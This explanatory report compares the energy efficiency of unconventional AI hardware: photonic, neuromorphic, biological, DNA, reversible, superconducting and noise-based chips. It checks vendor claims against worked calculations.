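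Its number format explains much of this. The chip divides each block of numbers by the largest one in it, so the whole block fits the narrow range that light can represent, and reverses the scaling afterwards. It also amplifies each analog result before converting it to digital, which lets a low-resolution converter detect small differences but risks clipping the largest values.

The chip's energy use is less impressive and shows no advantage over GPUs. Its four 128 × 128 cores do 65,536 MACs per pass, so 65.5 trillion operations a second implies a billion passes a second, counting each MAC as one operation. Dividing the power by the rate gives 1.2 pJ per MAC, roughly what the H100's circuits need for a 16-bit MAC. The GPU baseline that Kalinin and colleagues use, 4.5 TOPS/W at 8 bits, is equivalent to 0.44 pJ per MAC. The light in Lightmatter's cores handles shorter numbers than the 16-bit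 label suggests, so the fair comparison probably lies between the two. Lightmatter reached 1.2 pJ with electronics made on a 12 nm process, which is several generations old.

Lightelligence's PACE solves a different kind of problem, called an Ising problem. Each of many switches is either up or down, each pair adds a reward or penalty depending on their positions, and the aim is to find the best overall setting. Scheduling and routing problems can take this form. PACE multiplies the current setting by the matrix of rewards and penalties, adds some controlled noise, updates the switches and repeats. Physics World reports that its inputs are lists of 64 binary numbers.

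PACE is about a hundred times faster than a GPU on a small problem in which each pass has to wait for the previous one, because the GPU cannot use most of its parallel circuits. At 3 nanoseconds a pass, PACE does about 1.4 trillion MACs a second, some 300 times fewer than an H100 at full speed. Its advantage is therefore little evidence of how fast it would run neural networks, which offer plenty of parallel work. Lightelligence (2026) quotes a reviewer who praised the PACE paper for measuring the whole system, when others often extrapolate from small demonstrations. A successor card has a 128 × 128 matrix and 8-bit output (Lightelligence's *PACE® 2*). Lightelligence also backs a photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai, which Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, connects to China's search for alternatives to restricted American chips.

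Microsoft's machine avoids most data conversion by keeping the whole calculation analog. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine on panels of adjustable pixels, which dim the light according to the weights, and detectors add up what gets through. Analog electronics apply the nonlinear step and drive the LEDs with the result. This loop repeats until the values stop changing, and the machine converts them to digital only at that point. The loop also corrects some of its own noise, because values that noise pushes slightly off course move back toward the final ones.

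The machine recognised about 95% of handwritten digits with 256 weights in its optical loop, and about 98% when it ran 16 such networks in turn. However, a digital layer with 12,544 weights first processes each 784-pixel image, and another 160 weights turn the loop's output into an answer, so the loop held about 2% of the smaller version's weights. The loop settles in about 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers averaged its output over 6.4 microseconds, about 36 times as long, to reduce noise.

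Microsoft's figure of 500 TOPS/W is a projection for a machine that does not exist yet. It assumes 100 million weights and LEDs that switch 2 billion times a second, but the fastest setting measured on the present LEDs was 350 million times a second. Amplifiers for the detector signals would use 660 of the machine's 807 watts. The machine would also need models designed to repeat their calculations until the result settles, and ordinary language models are not designed that way.

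### Language models

Attention is hard for optical chips, as it is for analog memory, because both of the matrices it multiplies change with the conversation. A mesh that takes time to set its heaters is too slow for this. *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (2026) describes a design called Lightening-Transformer, which encodes both numbers in light and lets them interfere. One detector measures a brightness proportional to (x + y)², and the other a brightness proportional to (x − y)². The difference is 4xy, so for 3 and 2 the chip computes 25 − 1 = 24 and divides by 4 to get 6. The method handles negative numbers and can switch inputs in picoseconds. However, no weights stay in place, so the chip must convert both numbers from digital for each new use.

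Designs of this kind are mostly simulations. *MDTransformer* (2026), another proposal, notes that earlier photonic accelerators mainly targeted image networks. *Green Light* (2026) models six versions of a microring chip for running transformers on small devices, and finds that manufacturing the hardware produces more carbon per answer than running it. The chips that have been built are much smaller than the simulated designs. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted machine that researchers can use from standard AI software, but its optical core has nine inputs and three outputs. *LightIN*, a reconfigurable silicon chip, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices at about 6 bits and uses 1.875 pJ per MAC, more than an H100 does at 16 bits.

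The most direct result on language models in 2026 came in November from the German company Q.ANT, which announced that its photonic chip and an AMD GPU had together run a language model (Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*). The photonic chip replaced one computationally intensive attention layer with Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves of different frequencies. A Fourier transform mixes the tokens in a fixed way, so the chip does not need new weights for every conversation. This is a sensible use of optics, but it changes the model, and Q.ANT gave no figures for model size, speed, accuracy or energy use.

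Earlier in the year, Q.ANT ran an image generator and a forecasting model on its hardware. Its claim of 30 times better energy efficiency is a target for the photonic circuit alone (Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*). Still, the company announced its first commercial orders in May, through the cloud provider IONOS.

### The case for very large arrays

These small chips may be a poor guide to larger ones, because larger photonic arrays do more MACs per conversion. An N × N array needs N input and N output conversions but does N² MACs, so a 64 × 64 array does 32 MACs per conversion and a 1,024 × 1,024 array does 512. Light does not have to charge long wires, so a large array can in principle run at tens of billions of passes a second, and several colours can share the same components. Patel and Singh cite an analysis of transformers on optical hardware in which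 energy savings appeared mainly with large models and many simultaneous inputs.

The trend towards numbers with fewer bits also helps optical chips. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the energy of a digital multiplication about fourfold, but it cuts the light an optical chip needs by a factor of 256 under the photon-noise rule above.

Neurophos is developing a processor that computes with light. TechSpot reports a target of 470 petaFLOPS (470,000 trillion operations a second) at 4 bits, around ten times the speed of one Nvidia Rubin GPU at similar power. Tom's Hardware applies the tenfold figure to a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, which cannot be right because even the previous generation's rack delivers 720 petaFLOPS. The processor would use an array of about 1,000 × 1,000 elements running at 56 GHz. Peddie's *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power* gives the target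 as 1 to 2 kilowatts with 768 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

The published performance figures are hard to reconcile. One 1,024 × 1,024 array at 56 GHz does about 117 petaFLOPS, so reaching 470 petaFLOPS would take four arrays or a different way of counting. xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026) gives 2,000 petaFLOPS for a server with eight processors, or 250 each. At 16 bits, the server drops to 1.6 petaFLOPS, about as much as two H100s.

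Neurophos has demonstrated key parts of the optical core in silicon, according to Harold in *Neurophos*, but that is much less than a server. The company raised $110 million in January 2026. It has not shipped a product and expects its first systems around 2028.

Even if the optics work as planned, the chip needs data from memory fast enough to keep it busy. Peddie gives a memory speed of 20 trillion bytes a second, so a 470-petaFLOPS processor would need to do 23,500 FLOPs for every byte it reads, against 214 for the H100. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, which account for four FLOPs per token, so the processor would have to run almost 6,000 tokens through each batch of weights to stay busy. Writing an answer for one user supplies only one token at a time, but reading a long prompt can supply enough, and Harold reports that Neurophos is aiming at this stage in particular.

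Memory would also take much of the power. At the H100's energy per bit, reading HBM at that rate would use about 1.9 kilowatts, nearly all of Neurophos's upper target. At the lowest energy per bit given for HBM in the first section, it would still use 550 watts.

Lightmatter, the company that has come closest to running ordinary AI models on light, concedes that moving data would remain the limit. It now describes its photonic processor as a look ahead and says that "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips".

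## Can brain-inspired chips or living cells run AI?

Faster optical arithmetic does not remove the memory wall. Neuromorphic chips address it by storing weights beside the arithmetic circuits, as NorthPole does, and by computing only when a signal arrives.

### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking neuron keeps a running total, called its membrane potential. At each time step it adds the weights of the inputs that have just sent a spike. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike of its own and the total resets. In the "leaky" version, the total also shrinks a little at every step, so old inputs fade.

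The small layer from the first section shows how spikes can carry numbers. Its inputs of 1, 2 and 3 become one, two and three spikes over three time steps. Suppose the neuron for the first output, which has weights of 2, 1 and 1, fires when its total reaches 4 and then resets to 0. In the first step all three inputs spike, so the total reaches 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the neuron fires. In the second step the second and third inputs spike, bringing the total to 2. In the last step only the third input spikes, bringing it to 3. The spike, worth 4, and the remainder of 3 add up to the correct answer of 7, but the next layer receives only the spike. More time steps make the answer more precise but take more work. This neuron has already done six additions, while an ordinary layer would do three MACs for the same output.

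### When spikes save energy

An addition takes less energy than a MAC. *Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses figures common in this field for chips made at the old 45 nm node: 0.9 pJ for a 32-bit addition and 4.6 pJ for a 32-bit MAC. Each operation also needs a weight from memory. *STEP* (2025), a test platform for spiking transformers, uses 3.12 pJ per bit for a read from a 16-megabyte cache, or about 100 pJ for a 32-bit weight.

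Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and runs for four time steps. If 5% of the inputs spike at each step, the neuron does 1,000 × 4 × 0.05 = 200 additions. If 80% spike, it does 3,200.

| | Ordinary neuron | Spiking, 5% active | Spiking, 80% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 MACs | 200 additions | 3,200 additions |
| Arithmetic | 4,600 pJ | 180 pJ | 2,880 pJ |
| Fetching weights | 100,000 pJ | 20,000 pJ | 320,000 pJ |
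| Total | about 105,000 pJ | about 20,000 pJ | about 323,000 pJ |

At 5% activity the spiking neuron uses a fifth of the energy. At 80% it uses three times as much, even though its arithmetic still takes less energy. The two designs break even at about 26% activity, where the four steps together trigger roughly one weight fetch per input. Counting only the arithmetic would favour spikes in both cases, and *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) criticises many evaluations for doing so. *STEP* reports a similar result for transformers, where the spiking version used slightly less energy on arithmetic than a version with short numbers, but more overall once memory was included.

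The table still overstates the advantage of spiking networks, because an ordinary network doesn't need 32-bit numbers to do the same job. A neuron that spikes at most five times in five steps can send only six different values, which fit in 3 bits. Yan and colleagues therefore compare each spiking network with an ordinary one that uses equally short numbers. On hardware resembling Intel's Loihi chips, a five-step spiking network used less energy only if fewer than 5.7% of inputs spiked at each step.

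Real networks rarely stay below that level. On the ten-class image task from the earlier sections, a three-step network had 5.5% activity and roughly tied with its ordinary counterpart. A seven-step network was more accurate, but it had 8.2% activity and used 2.2 times the energy. These totals come from an energy model that uses activity measured on trained networks.

Part of the energy goes to sending the spikes. Yan and colleagues assume that sending one bit takes 3 pJ as a separate event, because each event needs its own routing information, and 0.25 pJ in a steady stream. Above roughly 12 to 17% activity, a chip would use less energy if it sent everything, including the zeros.

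Event-driven chips therefore suit jobs where little happens most of the time, such as monitoring a sensor or balancing a robot. *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025) describes two small control tasks of this kind. Balancing a simulated pole took 0.006 joules on the SpiNNaker2 chip and 0.145 joules on a GTX 1650, a cheap Nvidia graphics card. On the other task, the chip reduced energy use 32-fold. But networks this small leave a GPU almost idle, so the comparison is less favorable to the GPU than it would be on larger jobs. The energy needed to move data on and off the chip can also cancel the saving. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a single-chip SpiNNaker2 system used 10 to 100 times more energy than an ordinary processor or GPU on interfacing with the hardware.

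### The large machines

Intel's Loihi 2, a digital research chip from 2021, has about 120 small cores. Each core has its own memory, can simulate up to 8,192 neurons, and sends messages only for nonzero values. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has 1,152 of these chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. According to Intel, it holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses (the weighted connections between neurons) and draws at most 2,600 watts. Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point* gives Intel's efficiency figure as 15 TOPS/W at 8 bits. That is about three times the GPU baseline in Microsoft's optical-computing study, but below the 24 TOPS/W of EnCharge's analog module.

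Hala Point is a research machine. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* says its purpose is to let researchers there try brain-based computing on a large scale. Outside the laboratory, Ericsson has used Loihi 2 to look for efficiency gains in telecom networks.

SpiNNaker2 grew out of a project at the University of Manchester and uses many small conventional processors to simulate neurons. The company SpiNNcloud now sells supercomputers built from it and has sold one to Sandia, according to *Unconventional Computing*, a survey of the field by the Swiss science foundation GESDA.

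Zhejiang University in China has built the largest of these machines by neuron count, the Darwin Monkey, announced in August 2025. It has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on 960 Darwin 3 chips, and draws about 2,000 watts. The university's Darwin Mouse of 2020 had 120 million neurons (TechBriefly's *Chinese researchers unveil Darwin Monkey AI brain with 2B neurons*, 2025). insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) relays a Chinese state media report that the Darwin Monkey runs a "brain-like" model from the AI company DeepSeek to write text and solve logic and mathematics problems. A list of tasks doesn't show how fast or how well the machine does them, so the announcement gives little basis for comparing it with a GPU. The university also wants to use it to simulate the brains of macaques, mice and zebrafish.

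Comparisons between these machines and animal brains are loose. Intel likens Hala Point to an owl's brain, and Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* puts the Darwin Monkey roughly on par with a macaque's. But Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and the Darwin Monkey about 50, while neurons in a mammal's brain typically have thousands.

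Comparing the chips with one another is also difficult. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) write in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that research groups long reported results in different units, on tasks that favoured their own designs. A shared test suite called NeuroBench, proposed in 2023, is meant to fix this. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal also argue that legal thresholds counted in FLOPs do not fit chips that compute with spikes.

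### Language models

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of a neuromorphic chip on language, described in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They ran a model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Each weight is positive, negative or zero, and the nonzero weights share one size, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. The model also replaces attention with a fixed-size running summary of the text, so it has no growing cache to reread.

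The Loihi system generated 41.5 tokens a second at 0.4 joules per token. Transformers of similar size on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a GPU for small devices, generated about 13 to 15 tokens a second at 0.7 to 1.2 joules per token. But the two systems ran different models, and the Loihi model averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for one of the transformers, which had 500 million weights. The Loihi chips also did not run the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips.

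Loihi's advantage over an H100 running the same model depends on how much work the H100 can do in parallel. When writing text for one user, the H100 used about 10 joules per token, some 25 times as much as Loihi. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, which it could process largely in parallel, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token, while Loihi used 3.7 millijoules. Neuromorphic chips, like analog ones, look best when a single person uses the machine. Even then, Loihi is not the most efficient digital design, since NorthPole used only about two and a half times as much energy per token for a model over 20 times as large, though it was serving many users at once.

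Size is another obstacle. At 31 Loihi 2 chips per 370 million weights, a 70-billion-weight model would need about 5,900 chips, five times as many as Hala Point has.

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is much larger, but it has not run on a neuromorphic chip. Pan, Feng and colleagues (*SpikingBrain*, 2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open model with 7 billion weights, into two models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They trained these on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, using about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the data that training from scratch would take. The smaller model scored 65.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 74.2 for the original.

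On H100s, the 7-billion-weight model started answering a million-token prompt 26.5 times sooner than Qwen. The often-quoted hundredfold gain, for four million tokens, relies on an extrapolation of Qwen's speed. Both gains come from forms of attention that need less computation, and spikes have little to do with them. On a GPU the "spikes" are just small whole numbers, and when Pan and colleagues switched spike coding on and off in a smaller test model, the running time did not change.

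The claimed energy saving does depend on spikes, but it is an estimate for idealised hardware. Each input produced 1.13 spikes on average, which would use 0.034 pJ at 0.03 pJ per 8-bit addition. That is 43 times less than a 16-bit multiply-accumulate operation and about 7 times less than an 8-bit one. The estimate leaves out control circuits and the energy used to fetch weights. About 18% of the inputs never spiked, so an ideal chip could skip at most that share of the fetches. Loading one 8-bit weight from an H100's HBM takes more than 2,000 times as much energy as the arithmetic for each input, so the saving would hardly affect the total.

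A newer version, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), reports a more modest power reduction of about 47% compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, based on a simulated neuromorphic circuit. Converting its 4-billion-weight model took under 7,000 hours of A100 time, and the model kept over 95% of its original performance on general tests.

Spiking models can also be slower and use more energy than conventional models on ordinary hardware. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a spiking language model with 194 million weights that generated 22.8 tokens a second on an older Nvidia GPU. A GPT-2 model of about the same size generated 91.5 and used roughly a third of the energy per token.

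### Why training is the weak point

The backward pass calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the answer. Spikes make this hard because a small change to a neuron's total usually has no effect, but at the threshold it produces a whole spike. Researchers get around this by treating the jump as a smooth slope during training.

The training method must also work backwards through every time step, so it has to store each neuron's past states. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), the memory this needs grows with the length of time simulated. Energy use grows with it. In *SATA* (2022), which describes a training chip designed for spiking networks, training a small spiking network over eight time steps still took 1.27 times the energy of training an ordinary network, mostly because of memory.

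GPUs are also poorly suited to training spiking networks, because each neuron's total depends on the previous step and the steps cannot run in parallel. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues say conventional spiking neurons are a poor fit for large-scale training, and for this reason their own models leave out much of the neuron's time-dependent behaviour. Converting a trained transformer into a spiking network avoids most of the problem, but neuromorphic AI still depends on the GPUs that trained the original.

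Special hardware might make spiking networks easier to train. *SpikON* (2026) proposes an accelerator that trains them as the data arrives, and reports 11.5 times the energy efficiency of the GPU in Apple's M4 chip. The comparison covers only spiking networks, so it doesn't show that they take less energy to train than ordinary networks. GESDA's survey concludes that spiking systems still perform much worse than deep learning, and adds that the lack of shared software makes them much harder to build.

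### Living cells and DNA

Some researchers compute with living neurons. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs described DishBrain, a system of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons grown on an array of electrodes. Electrical pulses encoded the position of the ball in a simplified game of Pong, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The cells received a regular pulse after a hit and random noise after a miss. Rallies grew longer within about five minutes, though the cells still played poorly.

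Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained version, the CL1, in 2025. It has a similar number of neurons, and the company says it can keep them alive for up to six months. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to brain organoids, small balls of neurons grown from stem cells. Each has roughly 10,000 cells and lasts about 100 days.

Reservoir computing needs less control over the tissue because the experimenter trains only a small conventional program that interprets an organoid's response to a signal. Cai and colleagues used this method in 2023 to tell eight speakers apart by their vowels. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days as the organoid itself adapted.

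Living-cell computing is very far from running a modern AI model. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a GPU's circuits run more than a billion cycles a second. No two cultures grow the same connections, and nobody can set those connections one by one or copy them to another dish, so whatever a culture has learned is lost when it dies. GESDA expects the technology to serve mainly brain research and drug testing in the near term, and rates organoid computing the most uncertain of the approaches it covers. It also notes the ethical question of whether more complex organoids could become conscious.

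DNA computing uses molecules rather than living cells. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used it to look for a route that passes through each of seven cities once. He made DNA strands to represent the cities and the links between them, let them join at random in a test tube, and filtered out the wrong routes. The lab work took about a week. The method doesn't scale, because the number of possible routes grows too quickly as cities are added. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated in 1995 that solving the problem for 200 cities would take DNA weighing more than the Earth.

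In 2025 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at the California Institute of Technology described a DNA network that learns. It stores its weights as concentrations of certain strands, and molecules that encode the training examples raise those concentrations. The network learned to sort patterns of 100 bits into two classes. DNA strands are easier to reproduce than living tissue, because a laboratory can order the same sequences again. But the reactions take hours and use up their ingredients. The network is also small, since this task takes about 200 weights, while the larger Llama 3 model has 70 billion.

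## Can superconducting, reversible or noise-based chips beat the energy limits of transistors?

Most of the machines described so far save energy by moving fewer numbers or by doing the arithmetic in fewer steps. Superconducting, reversible and noise-based chips are designed to use less energy per step. Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of step, erasing a bit, and today's chips use far more than that.

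### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing a bit must release heat. A box holding a single gas molecule shows why. The molecule represents 0 in the left half of the box and 1 in the right half. Erasing the bit means ending at 0 whatever the starting value, so a piston pushes in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, with an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and V the remaining volume. The total work of halving the volume is kT × ln 2, and all of it leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is 1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules.

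A real transistor uses far more energy. Switching it charges or discharges a tiny capacitor, and each switch turns ½CV² into heat, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. With illustrative values of 0.1 femtofarads and 0.7 volts, this is about 2.5×10⁻¹⁷ joules. Berkeley Lab likewise says transistors and gates use thousands of times the energy of thermal vibration.

| Step | Energy in joules | Compared with the Landauer limit |
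|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, ideal case | 2.9×10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One transistor switch | 2.5×10⁻¹⁷ | about 8,500 |
| One 16-bit MAC on an H100 | about 10⁻¹² | about 350 million |
| Reading one 16-bit weight from the H100's HBM | 1.9×10⁻¹⁰ | about 65 billion |

A multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) takes as much energy as 40,000 bare transistor switches, partly because it uses thousands of transistors and partly because the chip must also charge the wires between them. Engineers cannot close this gap just by lowering the voltage, because transistors leak more current when less voltage is used to turn them off. Random thermal jitter would also start flipping bits as the switching energy neared the thermal energy.

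### Reversible chips

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy than the limit. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the information about which one is lost.

A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original values. A long calculation built from such gates would leave many intermediate values in memory. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that a machine can compute the answer, copy it onto blank bits,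 and then run the calculation in reverse to clear the intermediate values. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires space to hold those values until they are cleared.

Neural networks suit reversible computing fairly well in one respect, because adding a product to a running sum is already reversible. The machine still has the input and the weight, so it can subtract their product again. Rounding the sum, however, erases information.

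Present circuits use thousands of times more energy than the Landauer limit, so avoiding erasure matters mainly because it lets a chip recover electric charge. When a transistor connects a capacitor straight to the supply, half the energy drawn turns to heat. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, which engineers call adiabatic charging, the current stays small and the loss falls to (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance of the path, C is the capacitance and V is the final voltage. A ramp lasting ten times RC loses a tenth of CV², which is a fifth of the loss from sudden switching. The supply can then ramp back down and recover most of the charge, provided the circuit has kept the information about which capacitors are charged.

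Reversible computers save energy by running more slowly. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, calculated exactly how the heat falls as a reversible computer slows down. She told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That factor applies to power, because each operation loses half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations per second. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as the original for half the electricity. This approach suits AI because its work can be split across many chips.

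Using more chips at lower speeds to save energy is worthwhile only if chips are cheap compared with electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running it continuously for five years takes about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, or about $2,500 at 8 cents each. The chip has typically sold for ten times that or more. Buying a second one to halve the power bill would lose money, unless the buyer cannot get more power at any price. Slow chips also need less cooling, so engineers could pack them more closely and shorten the distance data travels, according to Quanta Magazine. But slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak current all the time and longer operations leak more.

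Vaire has tested these ideas on a chip called Ice River, made on a 22 nm process. Its power supply is an on-chip resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares this to a pendulum and an ordinary chip to a hammer. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 MHz. If the factor is the energy an ordinary version would use divided by the energy the chip used, the capacitors saved 44% and the adder 29%. The adder's saving is close to the figure of about 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*, which doubts that the result will persuade large data-centre operators to invest.

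In May 2025, Vaire claimed that its components could halve the electricity used by many computations (Kahn, 2025). The adder falls short of that, but Earley told eeNews Europe that her team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. She said the second chip would aim to compete on power, performance and area.

A 30% saving on arithmetic is small for this field, since moving from 45 nm to 7 nm saved about twice as much. At the H100's break-even point between arithmetic and memory, the same saving would cut total energy by only about 16%. To matter for AI, reversible logic would have to recover much more energy at a speed buyers accept.

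### Superconducting chips and the cost of cooling

Superconducting chips use metal with no electrical resistance for both their wires and their switches. Each switch, called a Josephson junction, consists of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. When the current through a junction exceeds a critical value, the junction emits a voltage pulse of a fixed size, and the presence or absence of a pulse can stand for 1 or 0. Each switching event uses roughly the critical current times the magnetic flux quantum, a constant equal to 2.07×10⁻¹⁵ webers. At a typical critical current of 100 microamps, this is about 2×10⁻¹⁹ joules, some 120 times less than the transistor switch above. The junctions can also run at tens of gigahertz.

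Most superconducting designs run in liquid helium at 4.2 kelvin, and keeping them that cold takes energy. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 watts, or (300 − 4.2)/4.2, to move each watt of the chip's heat to a room at 300 kelvin. Real plants need several hundred watts, and small ones can need thousands.

Cooling does not avoid the Landauer limit either. At 4.2 kelvin the limit is 4×10⁻²³ joules per bit, but an ideal refrigerator would use another 70 times as much energy to remove that heat. The total is then 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the same as the limit at room temperature.

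A cooling plant that uses 500 watts to remove each watt of heat raises the junction's switching energy from 2×10⁻¹⁹ joules to 10⁻¹⁶, about four times that of the bare transistor. The case for superconducting logic therefore rests largely on the energy it saves in wires. An ordinary wire 100 micrometres long has a capacitance of around 20 femtofarads, so sending one bit along it at 0.7 volts takes about 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules. A superconducting line carries the pulse almost without loss. If sending and receiving the bit took five junction switches, the total with cooling would be about 5×10⁻¹⁶ joules, ten times less. Chips that spend most of their energy on moving data would gain the most.

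Memory is the main obstacle for superconducting chips. A superconducting memory cell stores a bit as a current circulating in a loop, and the loop has to be long enough for a modest current to hold one flux quantum. At 100 microamps, this takes an inductance of about 20 picohenries. Narrow lines of niobium, the usual metal, provide very roughly one picohenry per micrometre, so the loop needs about 20 micrometres of line, which forms a square 5 micrometres on a side. An SRAM cell on a leading process occupies around 0.02 square micrometres, less than a thousandth of that area. A superconducting processor can therefore hold very little of a large model, and most of the weights have to stay in ordinary memory.

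Researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, are working on both problems. They use niobium titanium nitride, which gives more inductance in a shorter line and survives the temperatures of standard chip manufacturing. They also propose placing conventional memory nearby at 77 kelvin, where a perfect refrigerator needs only about 3 watts to remove each watt of heat. That memory would still use energy for each read, so the ceiling from the first section still applies.

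Snowcap Compute, an American startup with former Intel head Pat Gelsinger on its board, announced $23 million of funding in 2025. It said its superconducting chips would deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, including cooling. If cooling takes 500 watts for each watt the circuits use, the circuits would need to do the same work as a GPU with about 1/12,500 of the energy to meet that target. Snowcap planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026. IBM abandoned a superconducting computer in 1983. Some superconducting circuits are already on export-control lists.

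### Chips that compute with noise

Ordinary chips spend energy to keep thermal noise from flipping bits, while noise-based designs use that noise to make random choices. Their usual building block is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes as a circuit that fluctuates between 0 and 1. An input voltage sets how often it is 1.

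P-bits become useful when they influence one another. Suppose two p-bits each take their input from the other, with a coupling strength of 1. In the usual model, a p-bit pushed towards 1 with strength 1 has an 88% chance of being 1, and one pushed equally hard towards 0 has a 12% chance. As the two flicker, they agree 88% of the time. With thousands of p-bits and couplings set by training, the patterns that appear most often can resemble the training images, and each reading of the chip then gives a new image. UC Santa Barbara researchers networked 18 chips into a machine with a million p-bits.

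Noise-based chips appear well suited to generative AI, which works by drawing random samples. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random static and remove the noise in many small steps, often adding a little new randomness at each one.

Random sampling is a tiny share of the work in these models. A large language model does tens of billions of multiply-accumulate operations for each token, followed by one random draw. Even if that draw used no energy, the saving would be practically nothing. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) argues that diffusion models need not divide the work this way, and that designers gave nearly all of it to the neural network because GPUs run networks well. If sampling were fast, a p-bit machine working alongside a GPU could do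 more of the work. Noise-based hardware therefore depends on new kinds of model at least as much as on better circuits.

### Extropic's 10,000-fold claim

Extropic, an American startup, has made the best-known claim for noise-based chips. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the company's design could match a GPU on a simple image test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

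Earlier p-bit machines modelled a whole set of images with one network, and they tended to get stuck. In such a network every pattern has an energy, and likely patterns sit in low-energy valleys. Moving from a picture of a dog to one of an aeroplane means climbing the barrier between two valleys, and the chance of doing so falls exponentially with the barrier's height. For a barrier of 10 units, the chance is about 1 in 22,000 at each attempt. A better-trained network has deeper valleys, so it takes longer to produce independent images.

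Extropic's design uses a chain of p-bit networks, each of which removes some of the noise from an image, as in a diffusion model. Each network only has to make small changes to the image it receives, so the valleys in its energy landscape can stay shallow. The tested version has up to eight networks. Each is a 70 × 70 grid of p-bits, most of them connected to 12 neighbours, and updates all its p-bits about 250 times. Updating one p-bit once takes an estimated 2 femtojoules (2×10⁻¹⁵ joules), so generating an image with eight networks would take 8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 femtojoules, or about 20 billionths of a joule.

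The test images are small pictures of clothing in pure black and white, simplified from the standard Fashion-MNIST set. The comparison is with small image generators running on an A100. One type, a variational autoencoder, produces an image in a single pass and used between 0.00006 and 0.0025 joules per image, depending on quality. A 10,000-fold gap corresponds to an autoencoder that uses about 0.0002 joules per image, which is within that range.

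Extropic had not built the full machine. Jelinčič and colleagues simulated the networks on GPUs and measured only the circuit that produces random bits. It takes about 350 attojoules (0.35 femtojoules) per bit, under a fifth of the estimated 2 femtojoules. The rest of the estimate comes from physical models of the wiring, the clock and the circuit that adds up the neighbours' influence. The team concedes that these models almost certainly underestimate what a complete device would use, but expects the error to be within a factor of ten. A tenfold error would still leave a gain of about 1,000 times.

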